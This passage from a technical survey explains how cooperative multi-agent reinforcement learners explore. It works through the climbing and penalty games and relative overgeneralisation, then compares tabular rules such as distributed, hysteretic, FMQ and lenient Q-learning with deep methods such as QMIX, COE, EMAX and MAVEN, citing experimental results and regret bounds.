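Brânzei and Peres (2019), in *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation*, study how much players explore when they see each other's choices but not each other's rewards. One arm gives a reward with a known probability p and the other is risky. A lone player tries the risky arm if p is below a threshold g, the Gittins index, which is higher than the arm's expected success rate because the player can use what it learns in later rounds. Two players who maximise their joint reward explore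 at some values of p above g. Two players who each want to beat the other explore less than a lone player, because the rival can copy a discovery. If the risky arm's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and each round's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous round's, g is about 0.70, and the paper's bound implies that the rivals never explore when p is above about 0.61.

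Players with shared interests can still end up in a bad equilibrium. Brânzei and Peres describe one in which both players know that the right arm is better, but Bob returns to the left arm every few rounds because Alice would otherwise play left forever. Both would gain if they abandoned this arrangement together.

### Options that need several agents

Ledford and Regli (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate Under Threshold Rewards*, reverse the collision rule. An arm pays only if enough agents choose it in the same round, and those agents split the reward. The agents don't know how many are needed, and a reward of 0 can mean too few agents, bad luck or a decoy arm that never pays. Their test has three agents and five arms:

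| Arm | Chance of success | Reward | Agents needed | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 6 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 20 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 12 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 4 (decoy) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The best plan is to put all three agents on arm 2. The next best plan, with two agents on arm 3 and one on arm 1, earns 9. An agent that is alone on arm 2 always gets 0, so arm 2 looks worthless when agents explore separately.

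The T-Coop-UCB algorithm starts by assuming that every arm needs the whole team. In each round, the agents pool their observations, rank the arms by upper confidence bound and fill them in that order, assigning each arm as many agents as it seems to need. They lower an arm's estimated requirement when a smaller group gets a reward from it, and raise the estimate after a set number of failures. Averaged over 30 runs of 10,000 rounds, the team's reward was close to the best possible. Independent UCB1 learners succeeded mostly on the arms that need one agent. A version in which the agents shared observations and knew the true requirements also did worse, because it stopped choosing arm 2 after early failures.

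The evidence is narrow. Ledford and Regli prove no regret bound, and they assume free communication in every round. The algorithm also updates an arm's average only after a successful activation. If agents recognise an activation by its payout, that average reflects the size of the reward but not how often it comes. This test could not expose the problem, because the arms that pay rank in the same order whether or not frequency is counted. The poor result for independent learners may also depend on how they break ties. Three UCB1 learners that start together with the same tie-breaking order would always choose the same arm and receive equal shares, so they would come to favour arm 2 without communicating.

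## Why independent learners miss the best joint action

In the threshold problem, an agent that tried the best arm alone earned nothing. Other games punish the attempt. The climbing game of Claus and Boutilier gives two agents the same reward in every round, so their interests coincide completely. Yet agents that learn separately nearly always end up at a worse outcome than the best one. Each agent chooses a, b or c, and both receive the number in the table:

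| | Column player: a | Column player: b | Column player: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row player: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row player: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, (a, a) and (b, b). The pair (c, c) is not an equilibrium, because the row player can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to b.

### The path to the middling equilibrium

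Suppose both agents start by choosing at random. The row player's average reward is (11 − 30 + 0)/3 ≈ −6.3 for a, −5.7 for b and 1.7 for c. The column player's averages are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both agents therefore choose c more often as they explore less, although they can earn 11 only if both choose a.

Claus and Boutilier describe how the agents then move to (b, b). While the column player mostly plays c, the row player's occasional trials of b earn 6, so it switches to b. The column player then finds that b earns 7 against b and switches too. At (b, b), neither agent gains by changing its action alone, and a lone trial of a lowers both payoffs by 37 points. If the column player mixes a and b, the row player earns more on average from a than from b only when the column player plays a in more than 47% of rounds.

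Claus and Boutilier state a theorem that such learners reach an equilibrium with a probability that tends to 1, if they meet the conditions that a single Q-learner needs and also let the share of exploratory moves fall to zero. Leaving an equilibrium usually takes a dense run of exploratory moves, which becomes ever less likely, whereas one agent's exploration is enough to leave a non-equilibrium pair like (c, c). The theorem does not specify which equilibrium the agents reach. As exploration fades, each step along the path also takes longer than the last.

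Melo and Lopes (2007), in *Convergence of independent adaptive learners*, found a simple way to predict which joint action agents settle on under a related rule. Their agents draw a random sample of their own recent rounds and usually play the action with the highest average in it. The predicted chance of settling on a pair of actions is the share of all joint actions from which best replies lead to that pair. In one test, two matching pairs paid 1, two others paid 0.9, and every mismatch paid 0.75. This gives 37.5% for each better pair and 12.5% for each worse one, and the simulations matched. By the same count, agents in the climbing game would reach (a, a) one third of the time. Agents that start by averaging over random play do worse, because they start at (c, c), and every chain of best replies from there ends at (b, b).

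### Two separate troubles

Researchers call the first problem relative overgeneralisation. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) defines it as agents preferring a worse equilibrium because its actions do better when matched with arbitrary actions by the partner. The averages behind this preference can be perfectly accurate, but a team needs to know how good an action is when the partner plays the matching one.

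Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, give a test for games where this is likely. A joint action "shadows" an equilibrium if the lowest payoff when one agent deviates from the equilibrium is below the lowest payoff when one agent deviates from that joint action. In the climbing game, a single agent's deviation from (a, a) or (b, b) can bring −30, while one from (c, c) never brings less than 0, so (c, c) shadows both equilibria.

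The second problem, alter-exploration, can spoil a good outcome the agents have already found. Suppose both play a and estimate its value at 11, with a learning rate of 0.1. If the partner explores b once and the reward is −30, the agent's estimate for a falls to 6.9. After three such rounds in a row it is about −0.1, and the agent may abandon a. The partner then gets bad rewards when it plays a, and may change its own policy. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one of them explores in a given round is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.1, that is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten.

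Wei and Luke recorded an example in a noisier version of the climbing game. After about 2,000 rounds, both agents rated action a highest, but as they kept exploring, their estimates of its value fell, and they ended at (c, c).

### What a confidence bonus cannot fix

An agent using a UCB rule never stops trying an action for good, but whether this lets it learn that a is worth playing depends on when the other agent tries a.

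Suppose two independent UCB1 learners play the climbing game, with the bonus scaled up to the range of the rewards. If both begin by trying a, b and c in that order, they record rewards of 11, 7 and 5. Their records are identical, so they keep choosing the same action and play (a, a) in all but a small and shrinking share of rounds.

If the column player instead begins with b, c and a, the first three joint actions are (a, b), (b, c) and (c, a), which pay −30, 6 and 0. The row player's records for a, b and c then match the column player's records for b, c and a, respectively. Because both players use the same rule, they keep choosing these same pairs and never see any other joint action. They settle on (b, c), which pays 6 and is not even an equilibrium. The row player keeps trying a occasionally, but the column player always plays b in those rounds.

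Random tie-breaking or noisy rewards would break this lockstep, but the agents would then play action a together only by chance. If each agent independently plays a in 100 of 10,000 rounds, they play it together about once. If the partner plays b in the other 99 rounds in which an agent plays a, that agent's average reward for a is still −29.6.

An independent learner's average reward for action a is correct given how its partner behaves, and more data would only confirm it. UCB is optimistic about rewards, but this optimism fades as it collects samples. In the climbing game, learners need to be optimistic about their teammates. They should assume that a partner will learn to play its part, and keep assuming so after many bad rewards. Joint-action learners that use matrix UCB can find out that (a, a) gives a reward of 11, but each still has to expect the other to play a.

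Claus and Boutilier tried this second kind of optimism on joint-action learners in their penalty game. Both players receive a reward of 10 for the pairs (a, a) and (c, c), 2 for (b, b), and a penalty k when one chooses a and the other chooses c. All other pairs give 0. With k = −10, ordinary softmax learners sometimes ended at (b, b). Agents that rated each action by its best possible joint reward did poorly, because they could not agree on one of the two best pairs. When the agents weighted that reward by the probability that the partner would play the matching action, they reached a best pair every time.

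### Remembering only the best reward

An independent learner can be optimistic about its teammates without seeing their actions. Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed distributed Q-learning, in which an agent updates an estimate only upwards. In a matrix game the rule is

Q(a) ← max(Q(a), r).

In games with states, r becomes the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The agent ignores every lower reward, on the assumption that a teammate's action caused it.

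The agents now need to play the best joint action only once to learn it. If two agents have settled on b and each explores with probability 0.1, both draw a in the same round about once in 900 rounds. Each then records 11 and switches to a, and later miscoordination cannot lower the estimate. This deals with both relative overgeneralisation and alter-exploration.

The algorithm also has a convention for breaking ties such as the one in the penalty game. An agent keeps its current action until another has a strictly higher estimate. The first time the agents play (a, a) or (c, c), both receive 10 in the same round and adopt that pair. A later 10 from the other pair only equals their current estimate, so they do not switch.

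Lauer and Riedmiller's distributed Q-learning provably finds an optimal joint policy in cooperative Markov games with deterministic rewards and transitions. The proof fails if either is random, and a variant of the climbing game shows why. In the variant, (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of always giving 7. The average is still 7, so (a, a) is still best, but an agent that remembers only the highest reward for each action rates b at 14 and a at 11. In tests by Matignon and colleagues, distributed Q-learning found (a, a) in every trial of the original game and in 7% of trials of the variant.

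A low reward can come from a teammate's mistake, which the agent should ignore, or from bad luck, which it should count. An independent learner can't tell these apart because it sees the same reward in both cases.

### Rules between the average and the best

**Hysteretic Q-learning** uses two learning rates. If the reward is at least as high as the current estimate, the agent sets

Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + α r,

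and otherwise it uses the same formula with a smaller rate β in place of α. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, a partner's single slip from (a, a) lowers the estimate from 11 to 10.6 instead of 6.9.

The two requirements on β conflict. When both agents keep playing b in the 14-or-0 game, the estimate fluctuates around 14/(1 + β/α). At these rates that is 12.7, which is higher than the reward of 11 for a. The estimate falls below 11 only if β is more than about 27% of α, but a larger β makes the agent more sensitive to its partner's mistakes.

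**The FMQ heuristic**, short for Frequency Maximum Q-value, changes how the agent chooses and leaves the averages alone. Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, score each action by

E(a) = Q(a) + c × F(a) × Rmax(a),

where Rmax(a) is the highest reward the action has earned, F(a) is the share of its trials that earned it, and c is a weight. The agent then applies softmax exploration to the scores. A high reward that rarely comes counts for less than one that comes often.

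**Lenient learning** starts out forgiving and becomes stricter. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, developed the idea, and Wei and Luke extended it to games with states. Each action has a temperature T, which starts at 50 and falls by half a percent whenever the agent chooses that action. The agent always learns from a reward that is at least as high as its estimate. It learns from a lower one only with probability

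1 − e^(−1/(θT)),

where θ sets how long the leniency lasts. With θ = 1, the agent counts 2% of the low rewards at the beginning, 39% after about 640 trials of the action and 86% after about 920. It also chooses by softmax at first, and switches to the best-looking action once the average temperature falls below 2. The early leniency protects a while the partner is still choosing badly, and the later strictness corrects an inflated estimate of b.

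The next table gives the row player's long-run valuation of each action against a partner that chooses at random. The hysteretic column uses β = α/10 and gives the value at which upward and downward updates balance. The FMQ column uses c = 10.

| Action | Average | Hysteretic | Best reward | FMQ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −6.3 | 6.7 | 11 | 30.3 |
| b, if (b, b) pays 7 | −5.7 | 4.8 | 7 | 17.7 |
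| b, if (b, b) pays 14 or 0 | −5.7 | 6.1 | 14 | 17.7 |
| c | 1.7 | 4.2 | 5 | 18.3 |

Every rule except plain averaging ranks a first in the original game. In the 14-or-0 game, the best-reward rule ranks b first and the hysteretic rule's margin nearly disappears. The FMQ score stays the same because the maximum reward doubles while its frequency halves.

FMQ loses this advantage when every reward is random. Kapetanakis and Kudenko also devised a version of the game in which (a, a) yields 10 or 12, (b, b) yields 14 or 0, (c, c) yields 10 or 0, and a paired with b yields 5 or −65. The best pair, (a, a), still averages 11, but it now yields its maximum only half the time, as every other pair does. Against a random partner, FMQ scores c at 23.7, b at 17.7 and a at 13.7.

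FMQ is also sensitive to how agents explore. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2008), in *A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games*, found that its success in the original climbing game depended on gradually lowering the temperature. With a constant exploration rate of 0.1, it found (a, a) in only 23% of trials. An agent may have played action a 50 times by the time its partner first plays a with it. F(a) is 1/50 when they receive the reward of 11, so the new maximum adds little to the action's score.

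Their repaired version, recursive FMQ, resets F(a) to 1 at each new maximum and then lets it drift up or down with later rewards. It also drops the weight c, and scores an action by

E(a) = (1 − F(a)) Q(a) + F(a) Rmax(a).

Recursive FMQ gives an action its optimistic value if the action always yields its maximum reward, and a value close to its average reward if it seldom does. It found (a, a) in every trial of the original and 14-or-0 games with constant exploration, but in only 35% of trials when every reward was random.

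### How the rules compare

Matignon and colleagues' 2012 survey and Wei and Luke's paper tested many of the same rules on the three versions of the climbing game, and both tuned each rule to the game. The survey used 500 trials of up to 5,000 rounds, and Wei and Luke used 10,000 trials of 15,000 rounds. The table shows the percentage of trials that ended with (a, a) as the preferred joint action. The survey's figure comes first and Wei and Luke's second, with a dash where there was no test. For FMQ, the survey used the recursive version and Wei and Luke used the original.

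| Rule | (b, b) pays 7 | (b, b) pays 14 or 0 | All rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16 / 17 | – / 18 | – / 18 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100 / 100 | 7 / 28 | – / 39 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100 / 100 | 82 / 75 | 0 / 26 |
| FMQ | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 | 58 / 39 |
| Lenient learning | – / 100 | – / 99 | – / 90 |

The two sets of results agree closely where rewards are fixed and less well where they are random. Part of the difference for distributed Q-learning probably comes from Wei and Luke's tuning, which turned off its exploration in the 14-or-0 game and so gave it fewer chances to receive a misleading reward of 14.

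Lenient learning has performed best under heavy noise, but Wei and Luke had to match θ to the game. They used 10 million for the original game, 1,000 for the 14-or-0 version and 10 for the fully random one. At 10 million, an agent almost never learns from a low reward, which makes it nearly a distributed Q-learner. A designer who does not know how noisy the rewards are cannot choose θ this way. Success also fell sharply in the original game when the initial estimates were above about 10, because a lenient agent ignores the low rewards that would correct them.

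Ordinary Q-learning is even more sensitive to its settings. In the penalty game with k = −100, Matignon and colleagues used softmax exploration, started the temperature at 5,000 and multiplied it by a constant after each round. Over 3,000 rounds, the agents never reached a best pair with a constant of 0.9, but they did so in 62% of trials with 0.99, 97% with 0.997, and only 73% with 0.998. If the temperature falls too fast, the agents are left with misleading averages from random play, and if it falls too slowly, they are still exploring at the end.

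Noisy rewards are harder to interpret when there are more agents. Matignon and colleagues extended the penalty game to teams of up to five agents, with penalties of 100 and a suboptimal equilibrium whose random reward sometimes exceeded the best joint action's reward of 10. With two agents, ordinary and hysteretic Q-learning found a best joint action in at least 99% of trials. With five, ordinary Q-learning found one in 10% of trials, hysteretic Q-learning in 56% and recursive FMQ in 94%.

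However, recursive FMQ works only in matrix games. In the survey's simplest game with states, one agent chooses between a safe route with a reward of 7 and a route on which the two agents must match actions or lose 100. Distributed and hysteretic Q-learning always learned the better, risky route, and ordinary Q-learning did so in 6% of trials. When the reward for the safe route was either 14 or 0 instead of a fixed 7, hysteretic Q-learning succeeded in 39% of trials and distributed Q-learning in none.

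The survey concludes that no rule it tested copes with all the difficulties at once. It recommends distributed Q-learning when nothing in the game is random. Its largest experiment suggests that the number of agents matters less than how many of them affect one another. In a simulated surface of 270 actuators that push an object to a target, ordinary Q-learning got the object there in about 20 steps after 300 trials, against an ideal of 3. At most 16 actuators touched the object at any time. (Researchers later carried the hysteretic and lenient updates over to neural networks.)

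### Holding policies still while learning

Under all of these rules, an agent has to interpret its rewards while its partner keeps changing. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2017) instead divides time into long exploration phases, during which every agent follows a fixed baseline policy apart from occasional random actions. Each agent needs to see only the state, its own actions and its own rewards.

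1. During a phase, the agent runs ordinary Q-learning. With probability ρ it replaces its baseline action with a random one.
2. At the end of the phase, it lists the policies that its Q-values rate as best or within a small tolerance of best.
3. If its baseline is on the list, it keeps it. If not, it keeps it anyway with probability λ, and otherwise switches to a policy drawn from the list.
4. It resets its Q-values if necessary and starts the next phase.

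The partner's behaviour does not change within a phase, so single-agent theory applies, and a long enough phase gives accurate Q-values. The probability λ, which Arslan and Yüksel call inertia, stops agents from cycling between joint actions. Suppose the agents hold (a, b) in the climbing game. The row player's best reply is b and the column player's is a. If both switch, they hold (b, a), and if both switch again, they return to (a, b). With λ = 0.5, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them switches, which takes them to (a, a) or (b, b).

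Arslan and Yüksel prove convergence for weakly acyclic games, in which every joint policy can lead to a deterministic equilibrium through a series of strict best replies, each by a single agent. All games with a common reward belong to this class. If ρ and the tolerance are small enough, sufficiently long phases bring the probability that the baselines form an equilibrium arbitrarily close to 1. If the phases also lengthen fast enough, the agents settle permanently on one equilibrium with probability 1.

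As in Claus and Boutilier's theorem, the equilibrium the agents reach may not be the best one. Agents that play (b, b) throughout a phase learn quite accurately that a is worth about −30 against b, so they keep playing b. Accurate estimates solve the problems caused by a changing partner, but relative overgeneralisation can occur even when estimates are accurate.

The phases also have to be long. Arslan and Yüksel simulated a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a state that usually recorded whether both players had just cooperated. The game has two equilibria, one that sustains cooperation and one in which both players always defect, and they counted either as a success. Over 1,000 policy updates, the agents held an equilibrium 26% of the time with phases of 10 rounds, 93% with 100 rounds and 99% with 1,000 rounds. The 1,000-round phases required a million rounds of play in total, for a game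 with two states and two actions per player.

*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* adds exploration over whole policies. Its agents evaluate their current policies with a variant of Q-learning on a fast timescale and search through the possible policies on a slow one. The paper proves that independent learners reach the best joint policy in games with a common reward, the first such guarantee for stochastic games. The slow search matters because two agents that both happen to adopt action a in the climbing game can keep playing it long enough to measure its joint value, whereas an agent that explores a for a single move nearly always has a partner playing something else.

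## Directed exploration in deep cooperative reinforcement learning

The climbing game has nine joint actions, so two agents can try each one thousands of times. But five robots on a 32-by-32 grid can stand in about 10^15 arrangements, and a team in a warehouse or a video game rarely meets the same situation twice. A UCB bonus depends on how often the agent has tried an action in a given state. When nearly every count is zero, the bonus is equally large almost everywhere and can't guide exploration.

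Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network, which estimates the value of a new situation from similar ones. The estimate does not come with a count of the data behind it, so designers need a substitute. Many of them add a bonus reward for reaching novel states. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a reward only raises the value of states the agent has already visited. The reward can bring the agent back to those states, but only a bonus added directly to the value of an untried action, as in UCB, can attract the agent to a state for the first time.

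### Training together and acting separately

Most of the methods below train a team in a simulator, where the learning algorithm has access to the full state and every agent's actions. After training, each agent acts using only its own observations. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution.

During training, the algorithm learns a team value, Q_tot, for each joint action. Ten agents with six actions each have about 60 million joint actions, too many to compare at every step, so the algorithm builds the team value from one value per agent. Value decomposition networks (VDN) simply add them:

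Q_tot = Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂) + … + Qₙ(aₙ).

If every agent picks its highest-valued action, the sum is also at its maximum, so the ten agents compare only 60 numbers. QMIX combines the values more flexibly, through a small network whose weights depend on the state and are never negative, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), which uses QMIX for teams of language-model agents, keeps the weights non-negative by taking their absolute values.

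As Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *MAVEN*, explain, this structure implies that an agent's best action does not depend on what the others do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a game in which it does:

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **a₂** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **a₃** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

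When the agents explored uniformly at random, QMIX estimated the value of every action pair containing a₁ at −7.76, close to −8, the average of the five payoffs in those cells. It estimated the other pairs at near 0, so the agents chose a pair with payoff 0 instead of the pair with payoff 8. Relative overgeneralisation thus affects teams that train together as well as independent learners.

### Why epsilon-greedy rarely finds a joint move

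VDN and QMIX agents normally explore by epsilon-greedy, each on its own. Suppose a reward requires n agents to leave their current best-looking actions in the same step, each for one particular alternative. If each agent has k actions, the chance of this is (ε/k)^n per step. With six actions and ε = 0.05, it is

- one in 14,400 for two agents;
- one in 1.7 million for three;
- one in 207 million for four.

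Training on the tasks below often lasts only a few million steps, and the agents must also be in the right place when they make the move.

A larger ε makes the joint move more common, but even with ε = 1, three agents make it on average only once in 216 steps, so the network learns mostly from the other 215. Zhang and colleagues show that the training error weights each joint action by how often exploration samples it. A QMIX network that cannot fit every payoff therefore fits the frequent failures and underestimates the value of the rare success.

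Mahajan and colleagues prove a related result for a family of matrix games. Their lower bound on the probability that QMIX ends with an inferior joint action rises with the exploration rate. Experiments in *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) fit this result. Raising the exploration rate did not help the original QMIX, but it consistently improved a variant without the restriction on the weights.

### Bonuses that depend on teammates' choices

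In the climbing game, UCB learners kept trying the best action at different times. Zhao, Pan and colleagues, in *Conditionally Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), deal with this timing problem by letting the agents choose in a fixed order during training. Each agent takes the earlier agents' choices into account, and then all of them act at once. Agent i picks the action with the highest value of

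Q_i(a_i) + c √( 2 ln N(s, earlier choices) / N(s, earlier choices, a_i) ),

where N counts how often the team has been in state s and made those choices. The formula comes from UCT, a search method that applies UCB1 at every branching point of a decision tree.

Suppose two robots have been in the same state 100 times. Each has tried to lift a heavy box 10 times, but they have tried together only once. With c = 1, an ordinary UCB bonus for robot 2's lift is √(2 ln 100 / 10) ≈ 0.96 whatever robot 1 does. Under the conditional rule, if robot 1 has chosen to lift, robot 2's bonus is √(2 ln 10 / 1) ≈ 2.1 for lifting and √(2 ln 10 / 9) ≈ 0.7 for waiting. Robot 2's bonus for lifting is therefore largest when robot 1 is lifting too.

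The method (COE) also adds c/√N to the team's reward and a similar bonus to the estimated value of the next state, so that optimism about later steps reaches earlier ones. It drops all the bonuses after training.

With a single state and values that are true averages of rewards, COE performs a real UCB calculation, although the payoff of an early agent's choice shifts while the later agents learn. In larger tasks, the calculation only has the form of a confidence bound. COE compresses each state into a short code and counts visits to codes, so different states can share a count. Its values come from a neural network rather than from averaging N rewards, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them.

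Zhao and colleagues tested the idea in a one-state game with eight agents and three actions each. One of the 6,561 joint actions gave a reward with probability 0.9, and all the others gave one with the same lower probability of 0, 0.4 or 0.8. Over 50 runs, agents with conditional bonuses quickly found the best joint action, even if each kept its own reward averages. Agents with separate bonuses were slow to find it, and their results varied widely between runs.

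The larger tests used nine tasks, with QMIX as the basis for every method and five runs each. In the particle tasks, agents move around a plane. In foraging, agents gather food on a grid, and some items take several agents to collect. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of small battles in which each agent controls one unit. The table gives results for some of the tasks, averaged over training. The method EMC rewards agents for reaching situations where their own value predictions are poor.

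| Task | COE | COE with separate bonuses | EMC | MAVEN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles, Sparse Tag | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Particles, Sparse Spread | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Foraging, 4 agents, 3 items | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| StarCraft, 3 against 5 (win rate) | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Particles, Adversary | 17.8 | 17.7 | 16.7 | 19.6 | 18.2 |

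COE's advantage is clearest where rewards are sparse. MAVEN did best in Adversary, an easy task, and its win rate in the StarCraft battle was statistically indistinguishable from COE's. Variants whose value estimates also depended on earlier agents' choices did about as well as COE on most tasks, which suggests that the conditional bonuses produced most of the gain. The bonuses' main drawback is memory use, because the algorithm must store a count for every combination of state code and joint action it encounters.

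### Disagreement among several networks

A designer can also do without counts by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues, in *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), give each agent five value networks with different starting weights and different samples of the data. During training, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

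(mean of the five estimates) + β × (their standard deviation).

If the networks estimate 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for lifting and all estimate 0.5 for waiting, the mean is 0.4 for lifting and 0.5 for waiting. The estimates for lifting have a standard deviation of about 0.37, so with β = 1 the agent lifts.

In a team, the standard deviation bonus directs agents towards actions that may need coordination. Lifting earns a reward only when a partner lifts too, so its rewards vary with the partner's random exploration and the networks' estimates for it differ. Moving across an empty floor earns the same whatever the partner does. In a foraging task, the standard deviation for the pick-up action rose when the agents began to succeed occasionally. For QMIX agents, it fell back to the level of other actions once they succeeded almost every time.

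EMAX uses the formula of a UCB rule, but the standard deviation of five networks has no proven relation to the error of their mean. Networks that start with the same error can produce similar bad estimates, which makes the standard deviation small. The standard deviation can also be large because rewards are random for reasons unrelated to teammates.

Schäfer and colleagues tested EMAX on 21 tasks with a shared reward. It raised the final returns of independent deep Q-learning by 60%, VDN by 47% and QMIX by 538%, with improvements in 18, 16 and 20 of the tasks, respectively. The gain for QMIX is so large partly because plain QMIX had zero return on several tasks. In another 11 tasks, where each agent had its own reward, EMAX improved independent deep Q-learning by more than 180%.

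In the simulated warehouse, where a reward requires a long sequence of correct moves, QMIX learned nothing with or without EMAX, but independent learners with EMAX outperformed every baseline in four of the six tasks.

The exploration bonus accounts for only part of the gains. EMAX also uses the average of the five networks as its learning target, which makes training steadier, and after training each agent chooses actions by majority vote of its networks. When Schäfer and colleagues replaced the bonus with epsilon-greedy in an earlier version of the paper, results fell considerably in a foraging task but changed little in a particle task with frequent rewards. Five networks took about twice as long to train as one, and eight were no better than five.

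### Optimism only while exploring

Zhang and colleagues keep epsilon-greedy's structure and change what happens in the exploratory fraction of steps. In those steps, an agent draws an action by softmax from a second set of values, f, which a separate optimistic network learns. In the basic version, these values only move up:

f(a) ← f(a) + α (r − f(a)) if r > f(a), and f(a) stays the same otherwise.

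The rule resembles Lauer and Riedmiller's distributed Q-learning, but it affects only which actions the agents try. The main network still learns from every reward, good or bad.

The method first scales the optimistic values into a narrow range, so the softmax starts almost uniform, and then widens the range, up to 0 to 2 in one of the tasks. If one of six actions is at 2 and the rest are at 0, an exploring agent draws that action 60% of the time instead of 17%. For three agents with ε = 0.05, this raises the chance of the joint move from one in 1.7 million steps to about one in 38,000, if the optimistic network already assigns the right action the highest value. The network can learn this early in training, when ε is near 1 and the agents make the move by chance more often.

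The method uses no confidence bound. The optimistic value of an action estimates the best the action can yield, and it does not shrink however often the agent tries the action. Zhang and colleagues prove that f converges to the maximum reward. If rewards are random, f therefore has the same weakness as distributed Q-learning, and in the climbing game where (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0, it would direct exploration to b.

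In practice, the optimistic network also learns from results that are worse than predicted, but with a reduced weight. The weight was 0.01 in the simpler games and 0.5 in StarCraft, where the rule resembles hysteretic Q-learning with a fairly high learning rate for such results.

In the 8-or-−12 game, adding this exploration to QMIX raised its estimate for the best pair of actions from −7.76 to 7.8. A harder test was a pursuit game in which two predators earn 10 for capturing a prey in the same step, and a lone attempt brings a penalty. Without optimistic exploration, QMIX agents learned to do nothing, and VDN agents learned to capture with a penalty of 2 but not 4. Adding it let both methods succeed at either penalty. At the larger penalty, Zhang and colleagues also tried QMIX with ordinary epsilon-greedy, random noise on the values, or a curiosity reward, and the agents still learned to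 do nothing.

On six StarCraft maps, QMIX with optimistic exploration matched or beat the other methods, including two versions of QMIX that give low-value joint actions less weight in training. The comparison with plain QMIX is less informative than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues reduced ε slowly, over a million steps, and QMIX performs poorly with long random exploration.

### One random draw for the whole team

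Under epsilon-greedy, agents rarely make coordinated exploratory moves because each agent draws its own random numbers. In MAVEN, a method by Mahajan and colleagues, the team shares one random draw that stays fixed for the whole episode.

1. At the start of an episode, a top-level network draws a value z, for example one of 16 categories.
2. Every agent's action values depend on z, and each agent picks the action with its highest value given z.
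3. After the episode, the top-level network learns which values of z led to high team rewards, and the agents' networks learn by the usual QMIX method.

If the 16 categories were drawn uniformly and one of them led three agents to lift a box together, the team would try that joint move in one episode out of 16. The agents also stick to the plan, as in seed sampling, but in seed sampling each agent has its own seed so that the team spreads out.

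All 16 values of z could end up producing the same behaviour. To prevent this, MAVEN trains another network to guess z from what the agents did, and adds a term to the agents' training objective that favours behaviour from which z is easy to guess. In one StarCraft scenario, drawing z uniformly without this term gave the worst results, and drawing it uniformly with the term gave intermediate ones.

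Mahajan and colleagues built a ten-step game in which the first joint choice decides how much the team can earn at the end. QMIX settled on a total of 10, while MAVEN reached the best possible total, 13. On two of the hardest SMAC maps, MAVEN won substantially more often than QMIX and three other methods, and on easier maps it did about as well as QMIX. In another test, two agents could reach an enemy through a short or a long corridor, and the short one closed halfway through training. The MAVEN team soon switched to the long corridor, but the QMIX team never recovered.

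MAVEN does not estimate uncertainty, so it does not resemble a confidence bound even in form. It tries different joint behaviours whether or not they are likely to be informative, which may help explain its poor results on other tasks. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it scored below plain QMIX on all six tasks with sparse rewards. Schäfer and colleagues found that it earned no reward on several foraging tasks, where EMC and QMIX also failed.

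### Random noise with a regret bound

Among these methods, the one with the strongest guarantee solves a different cooperative problem. *Randomized Exploration in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies M agents that each act in their own copy of an environment and occasionally share their data, like the ten newcomers who pool their café scores. No agent's action affects another's reward, so the agents never need to coordinate their actions.

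In their first algorithm, an agent adds fresh random noise to every past reward in the shared record before each episode and fits a value function to the result. It repeats this several times and acts on the highest of the resulting estimates. The noise averages out where data are plentiful, so the estimates agree, but where data are scarce the estimates vary more and the highest one tends to be optimistic. A second algorithm adds the noise to the steps of the fitting procedure instead.

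Hsu and colleagues prove that, with enough repetitions, the highest estimate is at least as high as the true value with high probability, in every state and for every action, so it serves as an upper confidence bound. The proof assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of each state and action. In K episodes of H steps, the total regret of all M agents is at most of order d^(3/2) H² √(MK), up to logarithmic factors. Without communication the bound would be √M times larger, so sharing data cuts it tenfold for 100 agents. The result also covers agents whose environments differ slightly.

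The deep-network versions of both algorithms have no such guarantee. In one test, agents started near the left end of a chain of 25 states, with a reward of 0.001 close by and a reward of 1 at the far end. With three agents, both algorithms beat four standard deep Q-learning methods. They also did better in a version of Super Mario Bros. with four agents in different levels, and in a simulation of heating control in buildings.

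### Methods from 2026

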